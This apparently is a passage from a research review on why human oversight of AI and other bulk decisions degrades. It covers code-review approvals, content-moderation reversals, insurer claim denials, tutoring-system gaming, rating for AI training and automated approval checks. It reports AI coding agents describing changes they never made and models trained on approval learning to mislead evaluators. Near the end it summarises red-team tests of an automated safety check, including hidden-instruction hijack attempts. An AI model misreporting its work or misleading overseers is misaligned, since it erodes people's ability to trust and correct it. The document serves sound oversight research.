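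OpenAI's Codex was the only one of the five agents that often used headings and lists, but it also made smaller changes, so its results don't establish that structure improves review. Half of its finished pull requests took about a minute or less from opening to completion, and programmers accepted 83% of all those it submitted. Hardly anyone can check a code change in a minute, so in many cases the person who had set Codex to work had probably either looked at the code before the pull request was opened or not looked at all. Review speed is a poor measure of an explanation when reviewers can finish fastest by approving without reading.

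Descriptions can also be wrong. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of AI-written pull requests, including descriptions of changes that the agent had never made. These pull requests took 3.5 times as long to complete. A reviewer would encounter such a mismatch only about once in 60 pull requests, so he has little reason to compare every description with the code. The paper recommends that toolmakers flag such problems before a person starts reading. Software can run the quick checks it suggests, such as confirming that the pull request contains changes and that the description isn't too short for the amount of code.

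Programmers mostly ignore AI tools' comments on their code. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), programmers changed their code in response to 60% of valid comments from human reviewers, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools, depending on the tool. They ignored most AI comments about a pull request as a whole, and were more likely to act on those attached to a particular piece of code. The general comments may also have been vaguer, so position may not fully explain the difference. But a coding agent could easily put its explanation of a deletion beside the deleted lines, where a reviewer who skips the description would still see it.

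## Records from content moderation and other bulk case review

Content moderators, who decide which posts break a platform's rules, review far more items a day than programmers who review code. Their employers set daily targets, and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish how often they reverse their own decisions. Insurers keep similar records of the claims they deny. These records cover millions of real cases but, like programmers' approval logs, rarely show which decisions were wrong.

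### Twenty seconds an item

On some platforms, people no longer make most moderation decisions. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, of Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that automated systems decide nearly every item within their scope unless the law requires a person to decide. People mostly check samples to estimate how accurate the systems are.

Public records make it hard to tell whether a person or a machine made a moderation decision. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must tell users whether automation was used in a decision against them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that TikTok labelled most of its decisions as fully automated, while X labelled almost all of its decisions as manual, even though it made them nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in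 their summary reports but labelled no decisions as fully automated.

When people make the decisions, they have little time for each one. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes research by Tania Chatterjee on moderators in India, who check posts that an algorithm or a user has flagged. They routinely receive about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds if they take no breaks. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 600 to 800 items a day, or 36 to 48 seconds each.

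Chatterjee watched moderators work over screen share. They picked items they could assess quickly and left the complex ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words or phrases, because that was quicker than judging for themselves. A designer could easily fix part of this by making every verdict take the same number of steps.

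Other moderators ignore the AI's suggestions. Twelve of the 13 moderators interviewed for The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a Bloomberg report, said their AI tools made the job harder. One in Kazakhstan said the suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that she and her colleagues didn't even look at them. Another, who works for a TikTok contractor, put the failure rate at up to 70%. In one video, the AI pointed to a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. He corrects such mistakes, but this takes time away from more urgent problems.

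These are impressions from people who fear the AI will replace them, and TikTok told Bloomberg that it sets "firm quality benchmarks" for new moderation technology. But if the suggestions really are wrong that often, moderators are sensible to skip them. However, a moderator who has stopped looking won't notice if the suggestions improve.

### Reversals under the Digital Services Act

Users in the EU can complain to a platform about a moderation decision. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints, so platforms may not fully automate them. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through these complaints, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

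The reversal rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard calculated from platforms' reports, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, that they wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how it decided them.

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Wholly or partly reversed |
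|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

A reversal rate is as hard to interpret as an approval rate. YouTube's lower rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that its staff confirm decisions without looking, or that its users send in many weak complaints. YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same six months. TikTok's higher rate could mean worse decisions or more careful reviews. Since software makes most of TikTok's decisions, many of the reversed ones may be errors that no person was assigned to catch.

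Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. Maynard counted 7,770 decided disputes in the second half of 2025, of which platforms lost 85.5%. This rate may overstate how poor internal review is, because few users get this far and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Platforms also lose some disputes by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many cases in which this dispute body ruled for the user without examining the post, because the platform hadn't sent it the content.

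### What a count of reversals can establish

Platforms usually estimate their accuracy by having experts audit a random sample of decisions. The auditors share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking, so the audit can miss errors in the rulebook. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison propose using successful appeals as a cross-check. Because most people never appeal, successful appeals are a poor estimate of the total number of errors, but they can set a minimum.

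Let *D* be the number of removals and *R* the number that the platform later reversed. Some reversals don't reveal a mistake, for instance because the user supplied new evidence or the platform restored the post out of goodwill. If *ε* is the share of such reversals, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*.

Suppose a platform promises an error rate of no more than 3%, removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has then conceded errors in 4.7% of cases, so it has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals did not correct real errors. This holds even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. A low number of reversals doesn't show whether the platform kept its promise, because it could mean either few mistakes or few complaints. The method is purely theoretical so far.

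A company could apply the same reasoning to a coding agent by counting the approved commands that programmers later had to undo for reasons they could have seen when they approved them. Each of these is an error the programmer missed, so the total would give a minimum for overreliance without anyone rechecking the other approved commands.

Cases chosen at random for review give stronger evidence than appealed cases. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison cite a 2019 study by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on claims for veterans' benefits. The board sent a random 5% to 10% of its draft decisions to an extra quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back after a further appeal. People wrote these drafts, not an AI, and the reviewers may have looked carefully for the wrong things. Still, the result suggests that adding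 a human check may not prevent errors, even when the reviewers have the relevant expertise.

### Claims denied in batches

The best-known record of rapid sign-off comes from health insurance. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx, checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or procedure. If it isn't, a company doctor has to sign the denial. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said that signing 50 took 10 seconds.

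Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure and maintains that doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

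The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A doctor can confirm very quickly that a code isn't on a list, especially when software has already checked. But he can't find out that quickly whether the patient is an exception, because that information is in the file.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, according to Cigna's internal scorecards. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, at a minute per claim. A former executive who helped create the system told ProPublica that reviewing each denial would have meant hiring many more doctors. If the former employees are right, the process was meant for doctors to rubber-stamp denials, and their motivation hardly mattered.

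Another Cigna doctor wanted to review cases carefully but was not given enough time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Debby Day caught errors in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said her bosses put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. If she had worked as fast as they wanted, her review times would have looked like those of a doctor who didn't care.

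Appeals reveal only some of the wrong denials. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of appealed Cigna denials were overturned. If both figures held for PxDx, Cigna would have reversed about 4% of all PxDx denials. That 4% isn't a reliable minimum for the share of wrong denials, because Cigna says its doctors overturn denials when an appeal brings new information.

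A denial can be wrong even if an appeal fails. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed their claim for benefits under their insurance plans, but allowed some of them to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and violated California's unfair competition law. A ruling at this stage doesn't decide who is right, as Courthouse News points out. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked that the plaintiffs have until 29 October 2026 to argue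 that they should represent a wider class. At that point, the trial was scheduled for November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

### When the machine's finding is already on the screen

Logs don't show what a reviewer would have decided without the machine's suggestion. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' decisions with and without suggestions at Anoki, which uses AI to make 15-second video ads for products. Reviewers answer six questions about each ad, such as whether the product matches its catalogue photos. If an AI judge has found a problem, the question has an "Auto-flagged" tag, with the finding and its evidence underneath. A thumbs up copies the finding into the reviewer's answer, and a thumbs down rejects it. Reviewers can't submit until they have voted on every finding and nearly all of the ad has played.

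With the findings on screen, most reviewers of an ad marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who later saw the same 60 ads with the findings hidden marked it as wrong in an average of 26%. One person reviewed these ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without. Extra time doesn't explain the gap, because in reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes, the median time with findings, reviewers marked only 35% of scenes.

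The reviewers rejected 153 of 187 findings about mispronounced words, so they were not approving everything. But they accepted 75% of the findings about products. On a separate set of scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of the judge's product flags were right.

That may be overreliance, or the judge may have been right about most of the scenes it flagged. It flagged 70% of scenes in the review round, compared with 47% in the labelled set, so the ads under review probably had more defects. Based on the published figures, it appears to have flagged about a third of the clean scenes in the labelled set. If it did the same in the review round, about two-thirds of the scenes had a defect, more than four in five flags were right, and people working without the findings missed most of the defects. If it raised more false alarms in the review round, reviewers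 accepted many of them. The data fit both interpretations because nobody labelled these scenes independently.

The findings also seemed to help one reviewer sustain effort. Without them, the share of scenes the reviewer marked fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With them, the same reviewer marked 61% of scenes in the first 20 ads and 59% in the last 20. This result comes from one person in an exploratory analysis, and the findings may have supplied answers without improving attention.

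The judge's flags influenced where people looked. In scenes that several people reviewed, 26 of the 29 problems the judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. If reviewers come to rely on the flags, most of them will probably miss the defects that the judge misses.

### An AI's mark and a colleague's mark

People might defer to any suggestion, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. To test this, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

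Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less if they thought it came from an AI. Their own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points when the harsh mark was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, with teachers off by 1.94 points for a colleague's mark and 1.82 for an AI's.

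So the teachers did not simply defer to the AI. Whether the AI label mattered depended on the direction of the error, and its effect was small compared with how far off teachers were under either label. They only had to count the correct answers, but on average they left about half or more of the three-point error in place. They had little reason to be careful, since each completed survey earned a charity 50 cents and no real student was affected.

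Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. This is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both cases, and gave these ratings only after marking the work. The paper also reports a larger effect among younger and more technically confident teachers, but some of the group differences could be due to chance.

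In the online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, people gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. A high reversal rate may therefore reflect reviewers' overconfidence as well as careful review.

### Careless ratings in AI training

People who rate AI outputs for training also judge items in bulk, and developers often have no better evidence of which answer was best than the rating itself. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, warn that satisficing (settling for the first option that seems good enough) distorts these ratings. They note that researchers have rarely applied what psychologists know about such habits to ratings of open-ended text.

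Random carelessness does limited harm. Suppose attentive raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, and a fifth of all ratings come from people who choose at random. Raters as a whole then choose the better answer 74% of the time, and a developer can compensate by collecting less than double the number of ratings.

Shortcuts are worse. If the careless fifth always choose the longer answer, the better answer wins 84% of the time when it is longer but only 64% when it is shorter. Between two equally good answers, the longer one wins 60% of the time, so training rewards length. If more than three-eighths of the ratings came from such people, a worse answer would usually win when it was longer. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Raters who secretly let a language model choose could cause the same problem, and if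 they all used the same model, they would agree often enough to look reliable.

AISI treats raters' limited attention and other flaws as a problem of mechanism design, which means finding rules that produce good training signals from imperfect raters. It asks whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings or to people whose confidence matches their accuracy, combine several people's ratings, or let raters discuss their views first. Stated confidence is a risky guide when raters are unmotivated, because claiming to be certain takes no effort, whereas accuracy on questions with known answers is harder to fake. Combining ratings helps only if raters make different mistakes, and raters who all use the same shortcut will make the same ones.

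AISI also asks whether giving raters more time would help, given that they would produce fewer ratings, and whether people can learn how much time each choice deserves. Ideally, raters would decide very easy and very hard comparisons quickly, because further thought rarely changes the result, and spend their time on the ones in between. But a rater who earns a fixed amount per item has a reason to rush the ones in between too.

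## Evidence from tutoring: students who skip the explanation

Tutoring software has long given students explanations they didn't ask for and may not want. In *Gaming the System*, Baker traces the first report of students exploiting such software to 1973, when lessons ran on teletype machines. Modern programs log each hint a student opens and how soon the student clicks again. These logs are more informative than most approval records because the software can check whether each step is right.

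### Clicking through to the answer

Tutoring programs often give hints in stages. If a student has to find an angle, the first hint might be to look for angles on a straight line. The second gives the rule that these add up to 180 degrees, and the third gives the answer, 115. The answer comes last so that students do as much of the thinking as they can, but anyone who only wants the answer can get it in three quick clicks.

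Vincent Aleven, Kenneth Koedinger and their colleagues studied how students use this help. In a 2006 paper, 30% of students' actions were requests for one hint after another, made too quickly to read them, according to *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren* from LearnLab, an education research centre in Pittsburgh. Aleven and Koedinger found that students also often failed to ask for a hint even after several errors. LearnLab lists beliefs that could explain both habits, including that only the right answer matters and that only weak people ask for help.

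Students who click through the hints to the answer can still learn from it if they then work out why it is right, using it as a worked example. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used the timing of students' actions to build a measure of good use of the last hint, and it correlated highly with how much the students learned.

### Gaming the system

Researchers say students are "gaming the system" when they get right answers by exploiting the software instead of thinking about the material. Students may click through hints, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the program accepts one. Estimates across several systems suggest that 10% to 40% of students game the system at least some of the time, according to *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008).

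In the best-known study, *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a short unit on scatterplots. Two observers watched each student about eight times, for 20 seconds at a time, while pretending to look at someone else. Students were gaming in 3% of these observations, and 17 of the 70 did so at least once. Gaming was the only off-task behaviour reliably linked to lower scores on the final test. The correlation was −0.38 for gaming, −0.19 for chatting and −0.08 for inactivity.

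| Students | Score before the lesson | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed more than 10% of the time (8 students) | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, with equally low first scores (24 students) | 7% | 68% |
| All who never gamed (53 students) | 49% | 78% |

The comparison between the two groups of weak students is the most interesting, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = .10). The label "more than 10% of the time" is also more precise than the data allow. Observers saw gaming in 3% of the 563 observations, or about 17, so they must have caught most of the 17 gamers only once. A student caught once would count as a frequent gamer if observed eight times, but not if observed ten times.

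The correlation doesn't establish that gaming prevents learning, because students may game on the steps they find hardest. Baker and colleagues doubt that boredom causes gaming, since frequent gamers spent no more time than others on other off-task behaviour. They suggest that gamers either care more about finishing than learning, or no longer believe they can learn. In the second case, these students are more like the programmer who cannot judge the agent's requests than the one who doesn't try.

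Gaming also varies with the lesson. Baker describes a comparison of lessons on 79 features that found a cluster predicting much of the variation in gaming. According to LearnLab's *Closing the Loop*, students gamed more when problems lacked the extra text that writers add to make them interesting. Adding such text to approval prompts would probably backfire, because a hurried programmer would have more to skip.

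Supervision also reduces gaming, but only briefly. A colleague told Baker that students who gamed in her laboratory stopped when she asked them to. In classrooms, he writes, students typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away. Laboratory experiments could therefore easily overstate overseers' diligence.

### Getting students to explain

One remedy is to have students produce part of the explanation themselves. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text about the circulatory system as they read it. These students learned more than others who read the text twice.

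Many experiments have since tested such prompts for self-explanation. Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 results and found an average gain of 0.55 standard deviations, which would put a typical prompted learner ahead of about 71% of unprompted ones. Prompting learners to explain also worked better than giving them an instructor's explanation, according to ZME Science (2018). Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) breaks the results down by the form of the prompt:

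| Form of the prompt | Gain in standard deviations | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a blank | 0.90 | 2 |
| Instruction given in advance | 0.70 | 8 |
| Question | 0.56 | 36 |
| Command to explain | 0.40 | 12 |
| Multiple choice | 0.24 (not reliable) | 2 |

Fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts would be the most practical for a busy reviewer because both take seconds, but each has only two results, which is too few to rank them. Learners who were prompted to reflect on their own understanding gained only 0.19, which was not reliable either. Asking a programmer whether he is sure he has checked the command seems closest to these reflection prompts.

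A worked example with a gap leaves out a step of the solution for the student to supply, much like the partial explanations in experiments on AI advice. The fill-in-the-blank prompts are similar, but their blank is in the explanation and not necessarily in the solution. Prompts to explain helped less when people studied worked examples (0.36) than when they studied a text (0.79), so leaving a gap in an example may not produce the large gains the table suggests.

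It is unclear how well any of this works on unwilling students. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests taken straight after the lesson, and larger ones when students had help producing good explanations. It found much less evidence of gains in classrooms or after a delay. This gap is serious because classrooms include students who would rather be doing something else, and we can't tell from an average gain whether those students benefited.

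### Delayed hints and feedback on using help

Other remedies make skipping harder. Some designers added a delay before each new hint, and others removed the last hint. In 2004, Baker and colleagues wrote that nobody had conclusively shown that these changes had an effect. They warned of an arms race in which students find new ways to game each redesign, while the majority who never gamed the software put up with the delays. They suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, but said students might learn to fake effort.

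Aleven's group tried feedback instead. Their Help Tutor told students when they were using hints badly, for example by clicking through them. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* reports that the team had not achieved the effect they wanted under any conditions, and suspected that the feedback might work only with stronger students. They concluded that students who skip hints may lack motivation rather than knowledge. The software could put the right hint on the screen, but had "no influence on whether it is being read". In a 2011 paper, Roll, Aleven and colleagues did report better help-seeking after such feedback, so the approach may still work, though it seems least likely to help the students who need it most.

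### AI tutors that students can ignore

Unlike fixed hints, AI tutors can answer a student's own question. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested whether students use this ability. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, the researchers randomly chose grades in which students who were behind in maths would use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, during daily remedial sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and would guide students without giving answers.

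Records from 563 students in the second year cover about 100,000 exercises. Nearly all of these students (96%) tried the tutor at least once. But the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake. Most messages took little thought:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's question, without explanation | 39.4% |
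| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

The students' short answers are ambiguous, because a tutor that keeps asking questions encourages short answers. But few students asked the tutor about something that confused them. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat open automatically soon after the page loaded, and the share of exercises in which students sent a message did not detectably change. This was not a randomised comparison, but it suggests that designers can't count on people using an explanation just because it is on the screen.

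Each year, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than the others, roughly what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the tutor and how much from the extra practice. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

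Younger students given an AI reading program used it even less. In two trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of those working on their own never opened the program, despite having time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Having a person there to encourage them added only one to four minutes.

A design that required more participation did better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a platform called NUMI for one class period with more than 6,000 students in the same district. When students made a mistake, the ordinary version displayed a worked solution, while the AI version led them through the problem step by step. If students asked the AI for help getting started, they had to choose between the right first step and a plausible misconception before it explained which was right. Half of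 all students could move on only after three correct answers in a row.

Among students under this rule, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took 2.9 minutes longer. Some of the early advantage probably came from the help getting started. A week later, 40.2% of students with the AI correctly answered a question on the first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = .065). The rule alone made students 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row, but did not improve their results a week later.

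Unlike Khanmigo, NUMI stepped in when students made a mistake and prompted them to respond. It was also new to the students, and they used it for only one lesson, so its appeal might have worn off with longer use.

An AI that simply gives students answers can harm their learning. Oreopoulos and colleagues summarise an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and others (2025) in which high-school students practised maths with GPT-4. Students with unrestricted access did better in practice than students who never had the AI, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that guided students instead of giving answers avoided most of this harm but didn't improve their exam results.

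### How far an overseer resembles a student

Students in the Khanmigo trial more often had reason to seek help than a programmer has to read explanations. They made mistakes in 56% of exercises, whereas perhaps one or two of the programmer's two hundred requests are dangerous. If students rarely opened a chat that would have been useful in about half of the exercises, a programmer is unlikely to open an explanation that matters once in a hundred requests. However, a wrong approval could delete his project, while a student loses very little by answering wrong.

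The biggest difference between tutoring and oversight is the purpose of the explanation. A tutor withholds the answer because the student has to learn to find it, but an overseer only has to catch the error, no matter how easy the screen makes it. Hints for an overseer should therefore reverse the tutor's order and start with the decisive fact, such as that a folder contains the only copy of a file. Bastani's result is a reason for caution with beginners, who may never learn what commands do if the software always works it out for them, but it is not evidence that experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

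Requiring a short answer, a technique from tutoring, might also work with overseers. Before a risky deletion, the software could require the programmer to select which of two folders the command would remove. The software can check his answer against the command, though it can't check whether he wants the folder deleted. Someone who guesses would get about 10 of 20 such questions right on average, and 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so the employer could detect guessing without planting any errors. But a programmer can pick the correct folder without considering what is in it. The experiments on overseers are also less encouraging than those on students, since neither writing a reply to a warning nor answering questions about a plan brought a clear benefit. Graded questions might work better, but this would need testing.

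Feedback is harder to carry over from tutoring to oversight. A tutoring program can respond to a mistake within seconds because it has the right answer, while an overseer may never learn that he approved something harmful. Planted errors would make similar feedback possible. When a reviewer misses one, the tutoring results suggest immediately showing him the fact that would have revealed it, as NUMI did with wrong answers, instead of telling him in general that he reads too little, as the Help Tutor did.

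Long practice towards mastery is a poor model for oversight. It may help a programmer who cannot judge the requests, but an unmotivated programmer can already judge them, and practice does not eliminate complacency in people who monitor machines. A short run of successes is also weak evidence of vigilance. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors has a 22% chance of catching the next three in a row, so he will eventually pass a test that requires three in a row if he can keep trying.

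## Design proposals for the whole review process, and the case for fewer human checks

Better explanations and extra questions don't change the job itself, and the programmer still spends an afternoon reviewing requests that are nearly all harmless. Some researchers want to redesign the job to keep people engaged, while several technology companies would rather hand most of it to software. Both rely heavily on workshops, interviews and argument, and many of their proposals go beyond the experimental evidence.

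### Graders who were asked to oversee

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people from psychology and computer science, all with grading experience, to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. The researchers told them that university rules required a human check.

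Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. These participants were motivated enough to try to do more than the job required, but some still reported feeling useless, bored or tired after a single short session.

On reflection, the participants preferred to check only some of the tests, such as those with zero or full marks, or those just below the pass mark. Some also talked about picking the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, much as content moderators pick the posts that are quickest to review. One participant, who looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail, enjoyed the task more than the others did.

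The groups then designed interfaces on paper. Two groups removed the choice to accept or reject each test and kept only a button to finish the whole task, because having to decide on every test had led them to regrade. Another idea was a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny answers with other graders.

Faas and colleagues interpret these wishes using work design theory, which studies how the content and organisation of a job affect motivation. They use a model called SMART, named after five features of good work:

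| Feature | What it means | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied work that uses different skills | A mix of exercises, with borderline cases in their own area |
| Mastery | Knowing one's role and how well one is doing | Figures on how a correction changed the overall results |
| Autonomous | Some choice of method and timing | Sorting the tests and choosing which to check |
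| Relational | Contact with colleagues and the people affected | Sharing unusual answers, or adding feedback for students |
| Tolerable | A manageable load without conflicting duties | Asking the AI to re-mark a test instead of re-marking it oneself |

The features can conflict. Telling reviewers how many tests they haven't checked is a form of feedback, but it may push them back into checking everything. A friendly, human-like AI may make the work less lonely but also lead people to trust the AI too much.

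Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of these designs helps people catch errors. None of the participants had used AI to grade before, and a 20-minute task can't show what they would do after a month. In the experiments on cognitive forcing, people's opinions of an interface also predicted its effect poorly. The wish for variety and purpose is plausible, but an organisation that acts on it should measure errors caught as well as satisfaction. In *AI CHAOS!*, Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026) still list how to support overseers' motivation among open research questions.

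### Does overseeing wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue more pessimistically that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, people look for evidence and weigh alternatives less often, so they gradually lose the skills they need to judge that work. They also lose track of what the agent is doing and begin to approve whatever sounds fluent. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success in training, agents learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which weaken review further.

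Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Training on human approval taught models to mislead evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But a decline within one session doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The paper's evidence for lasting loss comes largely from people who use AI to write, study or do their own work, along with accounts by individual users. The difference matters because a break can help a tired reviewer but won't restore a lost skill, which takes practice.

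Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining several. The table shows whether researchers have tested the main ones on people checking AI.

| Remedy | Tested on AI oversight? |
|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Yes, with mixed results |
| Answer a question about assumptions before approving | Yes, with no reliable gain over a plain button |
| Let software check whatever needs no judgement | Yes, on coding commands, with good results |
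| Plant errors, and respond to misses with a break, rotation or retraining | As a measurement, yes; no known test of the response |
| Track review times and how often reviewers disagree with the AI | No known test of whether this improves review |
| Rotate people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | Only elsewhere; taking over a task by hand helped in a 1996 flight simulation |
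| Have people practise regularly without AI | Only elsewhere, in the same simulation, which measured vigilance and not skill |
| Enforce breaks | No known test; airports limit screening sessions, but little is known about the effect |
| Audit past decisions | Only elsewhere; extra reviews of veterans' claims made no appreciable difference |
| Use reviewers who don't benefit from approval | No known test |

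The paper acknowledges that monitoring reviewers has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Goodhart's law also applies: a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. For example, a programmer who knows that his employer tracks review times can leave a prompt open without reading it.

Separating the reviewer from the person who benefits may also leave the review to someone with less to lose. The programmer wants his bug fixed, which tempts him to approve, but the files at risk are his own. A separate reviewer has no reason to hurry the fix, but may have little reason to care about the files.

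Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools could solve the problem. But they argue that explanations depend on the same abilities that heavy AI use may erode, and that no interface can make up for a session that is too long.

### The case for automating routine approvals

People who would automate routine approvals argue that the human check barely works, so removing it loses little. In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89%. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) relays an interview with Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon. He expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to go from doing a good job to a poor one "pretty quickly", and compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Organisations that don't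 sell agents share part of this concern. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of multi-agent systems.

Automation can also make the remaining human checks more worthwhile. Suppose two of the programmer's 200 requests are dangerous, and software stops 89% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones. If he reviews only what the software stops, he sees about six requests, of which nearly a third are dangerous. If he has a 60% chance of catching an error and $5 at stake, reading each explanation is worth about 93 cents to him, compared with 3 cents if he reviews all 200. A minute of his time costs 25 cents, so he has a good reason to read.

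Anthropic's check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving requests by hand. At Anthropic, the check stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed.

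Outside tests of the check found both strengths and weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average even without it.

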